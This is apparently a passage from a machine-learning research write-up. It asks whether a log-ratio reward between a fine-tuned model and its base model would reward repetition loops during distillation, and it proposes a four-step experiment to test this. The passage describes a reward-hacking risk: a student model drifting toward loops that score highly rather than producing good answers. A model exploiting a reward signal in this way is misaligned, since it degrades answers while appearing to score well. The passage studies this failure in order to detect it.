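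Base models also seem to enter loops more often than their fine-tuned versions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced severe repetition in 4.2% of its answers before distillation, while the Qwen3-4B teacher produced none, although the difference in size may account for some of this. If the pattern holds for a base model and its own fine-tuned version, the log-ratio should penalize the first few repetitions. But the teacher's behaviour inside loops suggests that a fine-tuned model soon gives the repeated text as high a probability as a base model does. For example, if the fine-tuned model gives the first repeated sentence a probability of 0.01 and the second 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.8, the log-ratio falls by 2.3 and then by 0.7. If the two models' probabilities match from then on, a loop of 2,000 tokens lowers the score no more than one of 100. A good answer with a log-ratio of 5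 would still have a positive score after falling into a loop.

In ordinary distillation, a student gets its best possible average score, zero, by matching the teacher. A fixed log-ratio reward has no such stopping point, so the student can keep moving towards whatever text scores highest. If the fine-tuned model keeps assigning a loop even slightly higher probability than the base model does, every repetition adds to the total reward. The experiments that gave a teacher's log-ratio extra weight come closest to this. In some of them answers grew much longer, but it's unclear from length alone how much of the growth was repetition.

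A direct test could adapt the method that Yu and colleagues used. It would need several base models and versions of each fine-tuned on demonstrations, on preferences and on correct answers, because each kind of training could affect loops differently. For every pair, a researcher could:

1. collect loops written by both models, and build prefixes with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 repetitions;
2. compute the log-ratio of the next repetition at each point, keeping its sign, along with the log-ratio of stopping by any end marker;
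3. take finished answers, add loops of different lengths to them, and check how often the looping version outscores the original under a sum and under an average;
4. train a student against the log-ratio and track its repetition rate, answer length and accuracy.

The second step would show whether continuing a loop gets a higher reward than leaving it, and the third would show whether best-of-N selection would choose the damaged answer. The fourth step is necessary because training can lead the student to produce loops that neither original model would have written.
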